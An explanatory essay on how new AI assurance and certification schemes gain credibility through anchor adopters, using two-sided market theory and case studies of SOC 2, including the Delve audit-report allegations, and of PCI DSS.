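# How new AI assurance bodies gain credibility from anchor adopters

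## Why a new certificate starts with no value, and what early adopters change

Assurance means independently checking claims about a system or organisation and reporting the conclusion. A firm that rents software over the internet cannot see how the supplier guards its data, and a shopper cannot see what a coffee grower earned, so outside bodies check for them and issue a certificate or report. New bodies want to do the same for artificial intelligence. Some certify AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Others hope to audit the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

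A new AI assurance body's certificate starts with no value, however carefully the body does its checks. Buyers have never heard of the certificate, so a seller gains nothing by holding it, and while no seller holds it, buyers have no reason to learn what it means. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered certificates for trustworthy AI, it relayed in *Market Development* (2024) a commenter's warning that such schemes struggle to gain "sufficient legitimacy and credibility". It cited LEED, the American green building label, as a scheme that people had come to rely on.

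An anchor adopter has often helped schemes get past this stage. This is an early participant whose size or reputation persuades others to recognise the scheme or join it. Card networks played this role for payment security, and government agencies did for green building. Anyone deciding how far to trust a new certificate for AI has reason to ask what such participants received in return, and whether the criteria or the audits became weaker because of them.

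### Who does what in a scheme

Suppose a hospital is choosing a program that turns doctors' speech into notes, and the program's maker holds a certificate for its handling of patient data. The maker is the certified party, and the hospital is the relying buyer. The scheme owner writes and controls the certificate's criteria. An assessor, which may be a firm or a single auditor, has checked the maker against those criteria. An accreditation body may have confirmed that the assessor is competent and impartial.

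*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, divides the process into steps. The assessor gathers evidence by test, inspection or audit. Someone then decides from the evidence whether the maker meets the requirements, and the certifier issues a statement of that decision. Later checks, called surveillance, keep the statement valid.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. The international standard for product certifiers allows the scheme owner to be a government authority, a trade association, a group of certifiers or the certifier itself, according to the definition the EU's railway agency (ERA) reprints under *Scheme owner*. But according to StandardsPortal, a website of the American National Standards Institute, only third parties can certify or accredit. A seller may test and inspect its own product and declare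 that it conforms, and a buyer may test what it buys.

Accreditation is easy to overrate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as formal recognition that a certifier operates according to international standards, but says that it is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. A new scheme often has no system for accrediting certifiers, and it may also lack assessors, because firms have little reason to train auditors for a certificate that nobody orders. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, describes a trade-off in accrediting AI assessors: a high bar protects quality but may keep out young firms with better methods.

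### The chicken-and-egg problem

Economists have studied this problem in two-sided markets, in which a business serves two groups of customers and each group values it more when the other is large. Shops accept a payment card that many people carry, and people carry a card that many shops accept. A 2003 article by Bernard Caillaud and Bruno Jullien, with "Chicken & Egg" in its title, treats the launch of such a business as a single round of decisions. *Failure to Launch* (Evans and Schmalensee, 2010) lets the numbers on each side change over time. It shows that, under weak assumptions about how customers adjust, such a business must attract a critical mass of members on both sides to launch successfully. Above that level it grows by itself, and below that level it shrinks back towards nothing.

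*Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms* (ten Kate and Niels, 2024) explains why a platform with no participants can stay empty. People decide whether to join according to how many they expect on the other side. An equilibrium is a state in which those expectations come true, so nobody regrets the choice. There are typically three. In one, nobody expects anyone to join, so nobody does. In another, both sides are large. The third, between them, is unstable because a few more participants would draw in others and a few fewer would drive others away. Ten Kate and Niels define critical mass as this unstable point. Evans and Schmalensee had defined it as a frontier of combinations, with more participants on one side making up for fewer on the other. Ten Kate and Niels accept that idea in theory, but point out that locating the frontier requires knowing how fast each side reacts,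 which a founder rarely does.

They also give a condition for critical mass to exist. Growth can feed itself only where the product of the two sides' responses to each other exceeds 1. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% more buyers asking for a certificate brings 20% more certified sellers, a response of 2, and that 10% more certified sellers brings 8% more buyers, a response of 0.8. The product is 1.6, so the first 10% rise in buyers leads to a further 16% rise. A strong response on one side can therefore make up for a weak one on the other, but no critical mass exists if either side is put off by the other's growth.

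Unlike a payment card, a new certificate has a little value from the start, because a buyer who reads the criteria can learn something from a single certified seller, and a seller may learn something from its own audit. But reading the criteria takes time, and a buyer is unlikely to spend it when only one supplier in a hundred is certified. A buyer who demands a certificate that few suppliers hold also has few suppliers to choose from.

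### An example with invented numbers

Take a market of 100 sellers, all alike, and a new certificate. Every figure in the example is made up. The certificate costs a seller $40,000, counting both the audit and the preparation. If every buyer recognised it, it would bring the seller $200,000 in sales, which for simplicity count as clear gain. If only some purchases depend on the certificate, the gain shrinks in proportion, so a seller applies when

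share of purchases that depend on it × $200,000 > $40,000,

which means when the share is above 20%. Buyers have a threshold of their own and start asking for the certificate once 30% of sellers hold it.

At the start no purchases depend on the certificate, so an applicant would lose $40,000. Sellers therefore do not apply, and buyers do not ask for a certificate that no seller has. Each party is responding correctly to what the others are doing. A more thorough audit would not change this, because neither threshold depends on the quality of the audit.

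Now suppose one buyer makes 25% of all purchases, spread evenly over the sellers, and announces that it will buy only from certified suppliers. The certificate becomes worth $50,000 to each seller, or $10,000 after its cost. All 100 sellers apply, the certified share passes 30%, and the other buyers begin to ask for the certificate. A buyer that requires the certificate from its suppliers is called a buyer anchor, and one is enough to start adoption in this market.

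| Who moves first | Purchases that depend on the certificate | Gain to one certified seller, after cost | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | −$40,000 | No seller applies |
| One buyer with 15% of purchases | 15% | −$10,000 | No seller applies |
| One buyer with 25% of purchases | 25% | +$10,000 | All sellers apply, then other buyers ask |
| 30 sellers, no buyer | 0% at first | −$40,000 until buyers respond | Other buyers ask, if the 30 hold on |
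| (Adoption complete) | 100% | +$160,000 | The certificate sustains itself |

Small changes to the assumptions change this result. If only half of the extra sales is profit, the sellers' threshold doubles to 40% and the buyer with 25% is too small to start adoption. If the certificate costs $20,000 instead, the threshold falls to 10% and a buyer with 15% is enough. Ten Kate and Niels describe low opening prices as working the same way, more by lowering critical mass to the current level of participation than by raising participation.

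The number of sellers the buyer purchases from matters as well as its size. Had the large buyer bought everything from 20 of the 100 sellers, those 20 would have applied, and adoption would have stopped there, short of the 30% needed before anyone else joins. The buyer also has to keep its word. In the months between the announcement and the first finished audits, it is asking for a certificate that no seller holds. Ten Kate and Niels show that in such a lopsided position one side tends to grow while the other tends to shrink, and that demand alone does not determine which tendency prevails. A buyer that quietly accepts uncertified suppliers during the wait may end the scheme.

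Even very large buyers can fail to attract sellers. *Strategies for Two-Sided Markets* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2006) describes how car manufacturers organised Covisint, an online exchange for buying parts. Many parts makers refused to take part because they expected it to push their prices down, and Covisint stalled. *Platform Economics* (Evans, 2011) gives a similar account of other business exchanges of that period, in which sellers stayed away because they expected auctions to lower their prices, and buyers then lost interest. Part of the trouble was that buyers and sellers could already deal with each other directly. A strict requirement removes that alternative, so a buyer anchor that demands a certificate is in a stronger position than one that merely supports it. But a certificate that makes suppliers easier to compare may also make it easier for buyers to bargain down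 their prices, as the parts makers feared with Covisint, and in that case the $200,000 is too high.

### When sellers go first

Eisenmann and colleagues call participants who attract the other side of a market "marquee users". These include very large buyers, such as the US government, and high-profile suppliers, such as the big stores in a shopping mall. In certification, the equivalent of such a supplier is the seller anchor, which obtains the certificate for its own product or organisation.

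In the invented market, going first is much riskier for sellers than for the large buyer. Thirty sellers must apply, at a joint cost of $1.2 million, before any buyer asks for the certificate, and they gain nothing until then. If only 29 apply, the buyers never start asking and the sellers lose $1.16 million. The sellers also can't wait long for buyers to respond. Evans observes that early adopters who find little on the other side stop coming back, and if the certificate expires after a year, sellers must pay for a second one before they have earned anything from the first.

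A scheme can need fewer than thirty adopters if the first ones are well known. If buyers take three famous names as a sign that the rest will follow, three audits costing $120,000 may be enough. But each of those three adopters knows what its name is worth to the scheme owner and has little reason to lend it for free.

Shopping malls show how large the payment to an anchor can be. Well-known department stores draw shoppers who then visit the smaller shops. Pashigian and Gould (1998), in *Internalizing Externalities*, estimated that these anchor stores receive a rent subsidy of at least 72% per foot relative to other stores. The smaller tenants pay a premium for the shoppers the anchors bring. A scheme owner can copy this by waiving the fee for the first few sellers and charging later ones in full. It can also offer publicity, which costs it little and is worth more to the seller if the certificate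 later becomes well known.

Giving an anchor adopter a seat on the scheme's board or a say in the criteria is different from giving it a discount. A mall that discounts a store's rent gives up some income but leaves shoppers no worse informed, whereas a scheme owner that lets a seller help decide what the seller must prove changes what the certificate means to everyone who relies on it. An anchor adopter that funds, governs or helps write a scheme at its start is a founding partner, and it can be a buyer or a seller.

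An anchor adopter has much more bargaining power before a scheme reaches critical mass than after it. Eisenmann and colleagues note that conflict over the division of value is common when a few large users are crucial to getting a network going. In their example, Electronic Arts, then the largest developer of video games, refused for 18 months to make online versions of its games for Microsoft's Xbox Live service. When it agreed, Microsoft announced that it would stop developing sports games that competed with Electronic Arts' main titles. A scheme owner is in the same weak position before critical mass, and has to write its first criteria then.

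Contingent contracts, which Evans describes, reduce the need for concessions. Each party promises to join on condition that others do. MobiTV, a company that planned to put television on mobile phones, signed the phone operator Sprint on condition that the channels joined, and signed the channels on condition that Sprint joined. One acceptance was then enough to bring both sides in. Thirty sellers could sign such a contract so that none would risk $40,000 alone. It would assure each seller that the other sellers would join, but unless buyers also signed, the sellers would still have to trust that buyers would respond.

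### Other ways to start

A new certificate can gain value when a buyer requires it or when its first holders are respected. Schemes have also borrowed an existing profession's name, spent their founders' money or waited for a law. Each of these changes a different part of the calculation about whether a certificate is worth getting.

A trusted profession's name can lower the buyers' threshold. The accounting profession backs SOC 2, a report on the security of service companies, and a buyer who already trusts an accountant's signature has less to learn about a new document that carries one. If that lowered the threshold in the example from 30% of sellers to 5%, five audits would be enough to start the market, at a cost of $200,000.

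Founders can use money to lower the price sellers pay for certification. A donor or investor could pay the whole $1.2 million for the first thirty sellers, which is roughly what it costs to start this market without a large buyer. In practice the offer usually covers less than that, because a scheme owner can waive its fee but not the staff time a seller spends preparing. The remaining cost matters because, although Evans and Schmalensee allowed that some businesses grow from nothing without any push, ten Kate and Niels reply that this can happen only where joining is free.

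A legal mandate makes all purchases depend on the certificate at once, so neither threshold matters any longer. A mandate tends to arrive late, since legislators look for an existing standard to refer to. LEED, for example, gave lawmakers an objective standard on which to base building regulations, according to one of the comments that NTIA collected. The law can also encourage certification without requiring it. NTIA suggests that a certificate might serve as the basis for a "safe harbor", a rule that shields the certificate's holder from some legal liability. If that protection were worth $50,000 to each seller in the example, every seller would apply before any buyer had asked for the certificate.

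### Capture and weak criteria

Whatever a scheme gave up to get started, it may now have either or both of two problems, capture and weak criteria. Capture means that the parties the scheme is meant to check control its rules or judgements. Weak criteria are requirements a seller can meet without achieving what buyers think the certificate shows. People often infer capture from weak criteria, but a scheme can have either problem without the other.

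Carnahan and Phelps give an example of how criteria can be weak even without capture. A buyer wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe, but the standard covers only the cord and not the heating element. A committee could write such a standard because it was rushed or because none of its members understood heating elements.

A scheme owner might also lower its criteria deliberately, for reasons it could defend in public. An opinion piece on the business site Trellis gives an example for environmental labels. A very demanding label attracts five companies and reduces environmental impact by 400 units in total, while a looser one attracts 20 companies that each achieve a reduction of only 40 units, for a total of 800. The argument is sound for pollution, where small reductions add up, but much less convincing for a certificate of safety or security. The hospital with the dictation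 program wants to know whether that one product will leak its patients' records, and slight improvements to twenty other products don't help it.

Capture can exist while the criteria remain strong. Carnahan and Phelps contrast two standards for a water pipe, one that sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and one that requires copper of a given gauge and diameter. If makers of copper pipe controlled the committee and chose the second, buyers would still get safe pipes, but makers of steel pipe would lose the market. Large sellers could also shut out competitors by raising the cost of certification. In the invented market, a requirement that raised the price to $150,000 would raise the application threshold to 75% of purchases, but it would barely affect firms that already met the requirement for other reasons.

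Capture may also affect assessors' judgements without changing the written rules, as when an assessor passes an important client that fell short. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit calls a certificate without compliance a false positive, and warns that a race to the bottom among certifiers would damage trust in the honest ones too. Economists have modelled this pressure and tested it in the field. The coffee pot is a different kind of failure, because the standard omitted the heating element and every pot with a good cord complied. Accreditation and closer supervision of assessors can reduce false positives, but they do not fix a gap in the standard.

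### Do buyers press for stricter criteria than sellers?

In theory, schemes that start with buyer anchors should end up with stricter criteria than those that start with seller anchors. A buyer anchor suffers when a certified supplier turns out to be unsafe, and its suppliers bear most of the cost of stricter rules, at least at first, whereas a seller anchor pays that cost itself.

There are reasons to doubt it. A buyer may want a certificate mainly to show its own customers, or a court after an accident, and one that is easy to get does that nearly as well. It may also prefer a long list of certified suppliers to a short one, because competition keeps prices down. And a seller that already has high standards may favour strict criteria for the same reason the copper-pipe makers did.

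Research on environmental labels does not settle how much it matters who runs a label. An article in LSE Business Review (2018) reported that labels with independent sponsors have the strongest rules and labels with industry sponsors the weakest. For example, independent sponsors more often required third-party audits and improvement over time. That finding counts against giving sellers control. But van der Ven argues in *Beyond Greenwash* that a label's credibility depends on the businesses that use it, not on who runs it. He finds that labels aimed at large retailers with a consumer brand tend to be credible.

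Van der Ven's result is the closer of the two to the idea of a buyer anchor, since a large retailer buys from the certified suppliers and has a reputation to lose. But van der Ven (2015), in *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance*, measures compliance with best-practice guidelines, which he describes in terms of operating principles such as transparency and impartiality. A label could score well on those and still certify only the cord. A buyer without a consumer brand, such as a company choosing an AI tool for its own back office, also may not press as hard as a supermarket. Whether buyer anchors favour stricter criteria than seller anchors therefore has to be judged scheme by scheme, by looking at what the criteria required before the anchors arrived and what the scheme owner changed once it depended on them.

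## SOC 2: a security report backed by the accounting profession

SOC 2 is an attestation report in which an auditor gives a written opinion on a service company's stated controls for protecting its customers' data. Many large American businesses ask a software supplier for one before they sign a contract. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the criteria, and only licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) may sign the reports. A SOC 2 report gets its credibility from the auditors' reputation, so it is hard to say who the anchor adopter was, or whether there was one.

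### An accounting standard used as a security seal

SOC 2 replaced an older standard that suppliers had been misusing. Secureframe's *The History of SOC 2* dates that standard, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), to 1992. SAS 70 helped auditors check the accounts of companies that outsourced work. A company that paid an outside firm to run its payroll, for example, still had to publish correct wage figures, so its auditor needed to know whether the payroll firm's processes were reliable. Under SAS 70, the payroll firm could hire one auditor to examine its controls (its safeguards and checks) and share the report with all its clients' auditors. Those auditors had good reason to ask for the report, because without it they might have had to inspect the payroll firm themselves. Demand grew after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made companies listed in the United States assess their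 own financial controls.

As businesses handed more of their data to outside firms, suppliers began to offer SAS 70 reports as proof of security. Some advertised that they were "SAS 70 certified" or had "passed the SAS 70", but PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, pointed out that neither claim could be true. The report covered only the processing of financial transactions, although customers often believed it also covered privacy and availability. Zeltser's *Cloud Security Beyond SAS 70* reports that the research firm Gartner called the practice "deceptive and harmful". According to The Progressive Accountant's *AICPA updates SAS 70 for the cloud*, the AICPA maintained that a suitable standard for non-financial controls already existed and companies had used the wrong one.

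The misuse of SAS 70 helped the AICPA, because buyers had learned to ask suppliers for a document signed by an accountant. In June 2011 the AICPA withdrew SAS 70 and replaced it with three Service Organization Control reports. SOC 1 covers financial reporting, as SAS 70 had. SOC 2 covers security and related subjects in detail, and SOC 3 is a short public version of SOC 2. Accounting Today's *AICPA Offers Guidance on Next Generation of SAS 70* reported that the AICPA hoped SAS 70's brand recognition would carry over to the new reports. Some of the demand was already written into contracts that referred to SAS 70, and SCL's *Goodbye SAS70, Hello SSAE16*, an article for technology lawyers, asked whether those contracts should now name SOC 2 and SOC 3 instead.

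### Why SOC 2 spread and the earlier seals did not

The AICPA had tried to sell assurance about computer systems before SOC 2. In 1997 it and its Canadian counterpart launched WebTrust, a seal that online shops could display after an audit, then SysTrust, which covered the reliability of systems in general. Few companies bought either one, even though both carried the profession's name and relied on the same licensed auditors as SOC 2 would. The criteria also predated SOC 2's introduction in 2011. In 2009 the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, reported on proposed changes to an existing set that covered the same five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

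The difference probably came from who was expected to ask for the audit, since the profession's reputation can't explain it. WebTrust depended on shoppers who had never heard of it and could hardly insist on an audit before buying a book. A shop that wanted a badge could get a cheaper one, such as TRUSTe's privacy seal. But a company's purchasing department can hold up a contract until the supplier produces a report, and many departments were already used to doing this with SAS 70.

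SOC 3 is a fairly clean test of this explanation because it shares SOC 2's subject matter and auditors. The Journal of Accountancy names SOC 1 and SOC 2 as the two most common types, even though SOC 3 is the only one of the three with a public seal, according to Data Center Knowledge. If recognition by the general public were what mattered, SOC 3 should have done best. WebTrust itself survived in one part of the internet, where browser makers could insist on it. They came to require a WebTrust audit, or an equivalent, from the firms that vouch for the identity of websites, and a firm whose credentials the browsers reject has almost nothing to sell.

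### Was the profession an anchor adopter?

SOC 2's anchor was arguably a licensed profession with its own clients, whereas other schemes had a group of founding customers. The profession gave SOC 2 a ready supply of auditors, because the AICPA could call on thousands of firms that already audited the companies that would need the report. But the AICPA had the same firms in 1997, when it launched WebTrust. WebTrust's failure suggests that if buyers aren't in the habit of asking for a report, a trusted profession's name lowers their threshold much less than it did in the invented market.

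The profession also helped create demand for these reports, though it did so under SAS 70. Auditors who needed to rely on a payroll firm's figures could press their clients to get a report from the firm, much like a buyer anchor. These auditors belonged to the same profession as the auditors who wrote the reports. When SOC 2 arrived, requests increasingly came from corporate customers worried about data, and the AICPA attributed the new report to the growth of cloud computing and a market need.

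Some early backers of SOC reports had reputations of their own. Accounting Today reported that CPA2Biz, an AICPA subsidiary, planned to use the reports when vetting suppliers for one of its programmes, but one subsidiary's purchases could not have changed the market. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, had more influence. It endorsed the reports in 2013, and an AICPA executive told the Journal of Accountancy that she was delighted to have its "stamp of approval". Agcaoili and Barton (2013), in *CSA Drafts New SOC Position Paper*, presented the new reports as a way to end confusion among service companies, including cloud providers. The endorsement also promoted the Alliance's own work, because the Alliance wanted SOC 2 examinations of cloud companies to draw on its list of controls too. The endorsement came two years after the launch, which is late for an anchor adopter, but it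 may have sped up adoption among cloud companies.

SOC 2 therefore seems to have started above critical mass, with demand inherited from SAS 70, which the AICPA was about to abolish. There is little sign that the AICPA had to weaken the criteria to launch it. SAS 70 had no fixed list of security requirements, while SOC 2 introduced prescribed criteria and made the supplier's management answerable for its statements, as Zeltser acknowledges in an otherwise critical article, *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*.

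### How a SOC 2 examination works

The company that makes a dictation program for hospitals first decides which of its systems the examination will cover and which of the five categories to include. In principle that choice belongs to the company, as KSM's *What's New With SOC 2* explains, though the auditor must accurately disclose what the company has promised its customers. The company might choose only security and leave out privacy, even though its product handles patients' records.

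The AICPA publishes the criteria for each category as the Trust Services Criteria. They are general; one requires, in essence, that a company let only authorised people into its systems. The criteria come with "points of focus", which describe things a company might consider. A company need not have a control for every point, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. Each company writes its own controls. To meet the criterion on access, the dictation company might state that when someone leaves, it closes their account within one working day, while another company might allow a week.

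The auditor then examines whether those controls satisfy the criteria. A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. For example, the auditor might pick 25 people who left the dictation company during that period and check when each person's account was closed. Prog Leasing (2026), a lease-to-own company, has a Type II report for July 2024 to June 2025. It refers to controls that the company itself "designed, implemented, and operated".

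Different people have to write the different parts of a report:

| Part | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | The auditor | The scope of the work and the auditor's opinion |
| Management's assertion | The company | A signed statement that its description is accurate |
| System description | The company | Its services, its systems and its safeguards |
| Controls and tests | The company lists the controls; the auditor writes the tests and results | What the auditor checked and found |
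| Other information | The company (optional) | For example, why a control failed |

A SOC 2 audit produces a report with the auditor's opinion, not a certificate, and there is no pass mark. An auditor who finds that three of the 25 accounts stayed open too long records an exception. A serious problem leads to a qualified opinion, meaning that the auditor disagrees with part of what the company said. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, said that a SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, and that a badge would wrongly imply that every company had done the same things.

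Many buyers treat a SOC 2 report as a badge anyway, without reading it. The flexibility that lets one standard suit both a payroll firm and an AI start-up also lets a company meet it with a narrow set of promises. This is a form of weak criteria, but a careful reader can detect it because the report states what it covers. A hospital will notice that privacy is missing from the dictation company's report only if it reads the report rather than just asking whether one exists.

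The company being examined also chooses and pays the auditor. Economists have tested the effects of this arrangement in field experiments. Zeltser identifies the main gap in SOC 2 as the company's control over both the choice of auditor and the system's boundary. The hospital pays nothing for the report and has no contract with the auditor.

None of this shows whether companies with SOC 2 reports suffer fewer breaches. The articles that the Journal of Accountancy published in 2026 to defend the report's quality rely on professional standards and cite no study that compares breaches. Such a study would be hard to do well, because companies that seek a report may already care more about security or hold more data worth stealing, and a simple comparison would not separate those differences from the effect of the audit. Pawlicki's argument that companies without effective controls run a greater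 risk of a breach is plausible, but it does not show how many of those controls exist because of SOC 2.

### Who checks the auditors

SOC 2 relies on state licensing and peer review rather than an accreditation body of the kind described earlier. In peer review, one accounting firm inspects another's work, normally every three years. According to SOC 2 Auditors, a directory of audit firms, a firm that performs SOC 2 examinations must undergo the broader type of review, which covers its whole system of quality control and a selection of its engagements. State societies of accountants run most reviews. A firm can pass, pass with deficiencies or fail, and only firms in good standing may review others.

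This gives the accounting profession control of the criteria, the audits and the inspection of the auditors. The scheme's stated purpose is to check service companies, and the auditors are outsiders to those companies. If the scheme were meant to keep auditors in check, the profession's control would be a form of capture. The more practical weakness is that peer review developed around firms that knew their clients and spent weeks on each engagement. A new kind of company has since changed the way many SOC 2 auditors get work.

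### Compliance-automation firms

Dozens of companies now sell software that helps suppliers prepare for a SOC 2 examination. The better tools connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, so the client doesn't have to send the auditor screenshots. Soon after the AICPA issued guidance on these tools in June 2021, *AICPA FAQs on SOC 2 Automation Tools*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, put their venture funding at more than $200 million and noted that some vendors were already bundling the software with a low-cost audit.

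The software vendors cannot sign the reports, so they refer customers to accounting firms that can, which gives them leverage over the auditors. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, describes vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours and dominate online searches for SOC 2 services. If an auditor gets most of its clients from one such vendor, it has a reason to avoid reporting exceptions or missing deadlines, because the vendor can send future customers elsewhere. This pressure can be stronger than the usual pressure to go easy on a paying client, since a single client rarely accounts for so much of a firm's income.

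Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the journal that some firms' reports are identical except for the client's logo. O'Brien and the others quoted sit on the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group and work for firms that lose business to cheaper rivals, so they have an interest in making this criticism. Accounting Today's *SOC 2 reports reimagined* gives an opposing view from inside the profession, arguing that auditors who shun the tools are trying to keep the work "hard" and that examinations will keep getting easier, faster and cheaper. Both sides could be right. Collecting evidence by computer makes an audit cheaper without making it worse, but auditors still have to decide what to test and judge what the evidence means. A low price is worrying mainly when it leaves no time for that work.

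### The allegations against Delve

The most serious accusations concern Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023 that went through the Y Combinator programme and raised $32 million in July 2025. Delve promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who worked for a former customer accused it of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer relied on a spreadsheet of customers' reports that had been open to anyone with the link.

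The leak yielded 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. A search for one stock sentence, about software that protects staff computers, found it in 493 of the 494 reports. The search covered only that sentence, so the reports may differ elsewhere. The sentence is part of the system description, which the audited company has to provide and may well base on a template. Taken alone, the count shows that Delve's customers used the same template, but it reveals little about their audits.

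The test results are harder to explain, because the auditor is supposed to write them. In all 259 Type II reports in the leak, deepdelver found the same sentence, with the same word missing, stating that the auditor could not test the control for security incidents because there had been none. That would be unremarkable in any one report, since a small company may easily go three months without a reported incident. But all the reports also stated that the company had not lost a customer or made significant changes to key staff. If each company had a 99% chance of keeping every customer for the period, which is generous, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all 259 would do so is 0.99^259, or about 7%. At 90% each, it is roughly one in 700 billion.

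Some of the drafts already contained test results and a final opinion although the customer had not yet filled in its description of itself. Others had been generated from rows of keyboard mashing such as "sdf", which then appeared in the finished text. These may have been placeholders for the auditor to check and correct later, which would be poor practice but not fraud if real audits followed. To test this, deepdelver compared drafts with final reports that some customers had published, and found no difference in the wording apart from the auditor's signature. The published comparisons cover only a few companies. They are still the strongest evidence in the article that nobody revised the conclusions, though an auditor who did all the tests and agreed with the draft would also have left the wording unchanged.

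The prices raise a similar question. Delve first quoted the writer's company $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added a second security standard and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. The writer also reports that a contact at an audit company offered directly to do the examinations for both standards for less than $2,000. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 13 hours of work.

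Delve denies the accusations. After the leak, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the claims were false and their reports remained valid. The company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. It also said "We have never signed an audit report" and compared itself to tax preparation software, according to Infinity Compliance. In April it said an internal investigation had found a malicious actor posing as a customer. That may explain how someone obtained material, but not why the test results matched. If Delve is right that it never signed a report, that question is one for the accountants who did.

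Some facts are undisputed. Kaushik's own message to customers acknowledged that a document with links to draft audit reports had been publicly visible. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator* records the split between the two companies. Customers including Lovable, a well-known AI coding company, announced they were moving to other platforms. On April 4, 2026, Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had taken formal action. Partners and customers had lost confidence by then, but no authority had found that auditors signed reports without doing the work.

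Seller anchors played a part in Delve's growth, if the writer's account is accurate. Delve's salespeople kept mentioning Lovable, and the writer's company reasoned that a service good enough for Lovable must be doing something right. The writer later obtained Lovable's SOC 2 report and found that it came from a more established audit firm than the two that handled more than 99% of Delve's recent customers, so it was poor evidence of what other customers were getting. The writer also says that quite a few large buyers ticked a box without opening the company's report, while others asked detailed questions that the company could not answer honestly, and it lost deals as a result.

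### How the AICPA has responded

The AICPA warned about fast, cheap reports before the accusations became public, and later issued more specific guidance. It has no direct power over software vendors, which are not members, so it has told auditors which arrangements to refuse. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, from April 2026, lists warning signs such as heavy dependence on one vendor's referrals, deadlines set by the vendor, and packages in which the vendor fixes the audit fee. Auditors are not allowed to benefit from advertising that guarantees a clean result. They must decline the work if no safeguard can reduce a serious threat to their independence to an acceptable level.

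Changes to peer review may matter more than guidance, which will not by itself stop an auditor who is willing to sign anything. A reviewer who looks at one SOC 2 file cannot see that it matches hundreds of others. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that one file is often not enough, and that if they find signs of elevated risk they should compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests can lead a reviewer to judge the work "nonconforming", and the firm may then have to let an outsider check its completed engagements. AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews from June 1.

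Reviewing five files should be enough to catch a firm that copies every report, since any two would match. It is much less likely to catch a firm that cuts corners occasionally. If one engagement in twenty is bad, five chosen at random will miss all the bad ones 77% of the time. Peer review also depends on the firm taking part. Pawlicki told the Journal of Accountancy that some signatories might be unlicensed or outside the peer review system. Pawlicki said they would be breaking state law, so enforcement is left to the states. The AICPA is also considering a "SOC Quality Center", a badge for participating firms, but buyers who do not read the report would have to learn to look for this second badge.

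### The 2026 revision of the criteria

On October 28, 2026, the AICPA proposed a new version of the Trust Services Criteria, with comments due by January 15, 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft merges overlapping criteria, drops some and adds others. It also has new points of focus for AI, including model monitoring, poisoned training data and attempts to manipulate a model through its prompts. If the AICPA approves it, the new version will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, and companies may adopt it sooner. In November, the AICPA also opened a consultation on the criteria for describing a company's systems, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

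The proposal goes further than the last update, in 2022, when the AICPA revised the points of focus but not the criteria (EY, 2022). Clearer criteria might make a thin report easier to spot, but they cannot stop an auditor from signing one without doing the tests. Even with the AI additions, the dictation company could receive a clean SOC 2 report in 2028 without a separate control for each AI risk on the list, if points of focus keep their present status and its auditor agrees that it meets the broader criteria. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a separate certification for AI systems and agents that the AICPA offers jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

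## PCI DSS: a security standard imposed by the card networks

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules for every business that stores, processes or transmits payment card data. The card networks wrote the standard and made compliance a condition of accepting their cards, so they never had to persuade shops that the certificate was worth having. SOC 2, by contrast, spread as one corporate customer after another asked suppliers for a report.

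### One standard from five companies

Visa launched a security programme in 2001. The other card companies ran separate ones, so a shop that accepted several cards had to follow several sets of rules. In December 2004 the companies combined their programmes into the first version of PCI DSS. In September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard and approve the firms that check compliance with it.

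The council is the scheme owner and the five companies are its founding partners. The companies also act much like buyer anchors, because they demand the certificate, but the merchants are their customers rather than their suppliers. This gives the companies more power than most buyers have. A supplier that loses one large customer can look for others. At a 2009 congressional hearing on whether the standard worked, however, Michael Jones, chief information officer of the American craft chain Michaels, said that a retailer like Michaels could not survive without taking Visa (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2010).

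### How the networks enforce the standard

Visa enforces the standard on shops through their acquirers, the banks that receive their card payments. Visa's rules bind the acquirer, which in turn binds the shop by contract. If a large shop does not comply, Visa can fine the acquirer, which has an incentive to pass the cost on to the shop. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* tells acquirers that they are responsible for any such penalty and must not present it as one that Visa has imposed on the shop. The card networks could use these contracts without waiting for a law, whereas a scheme for AI audits might have to wait for one.

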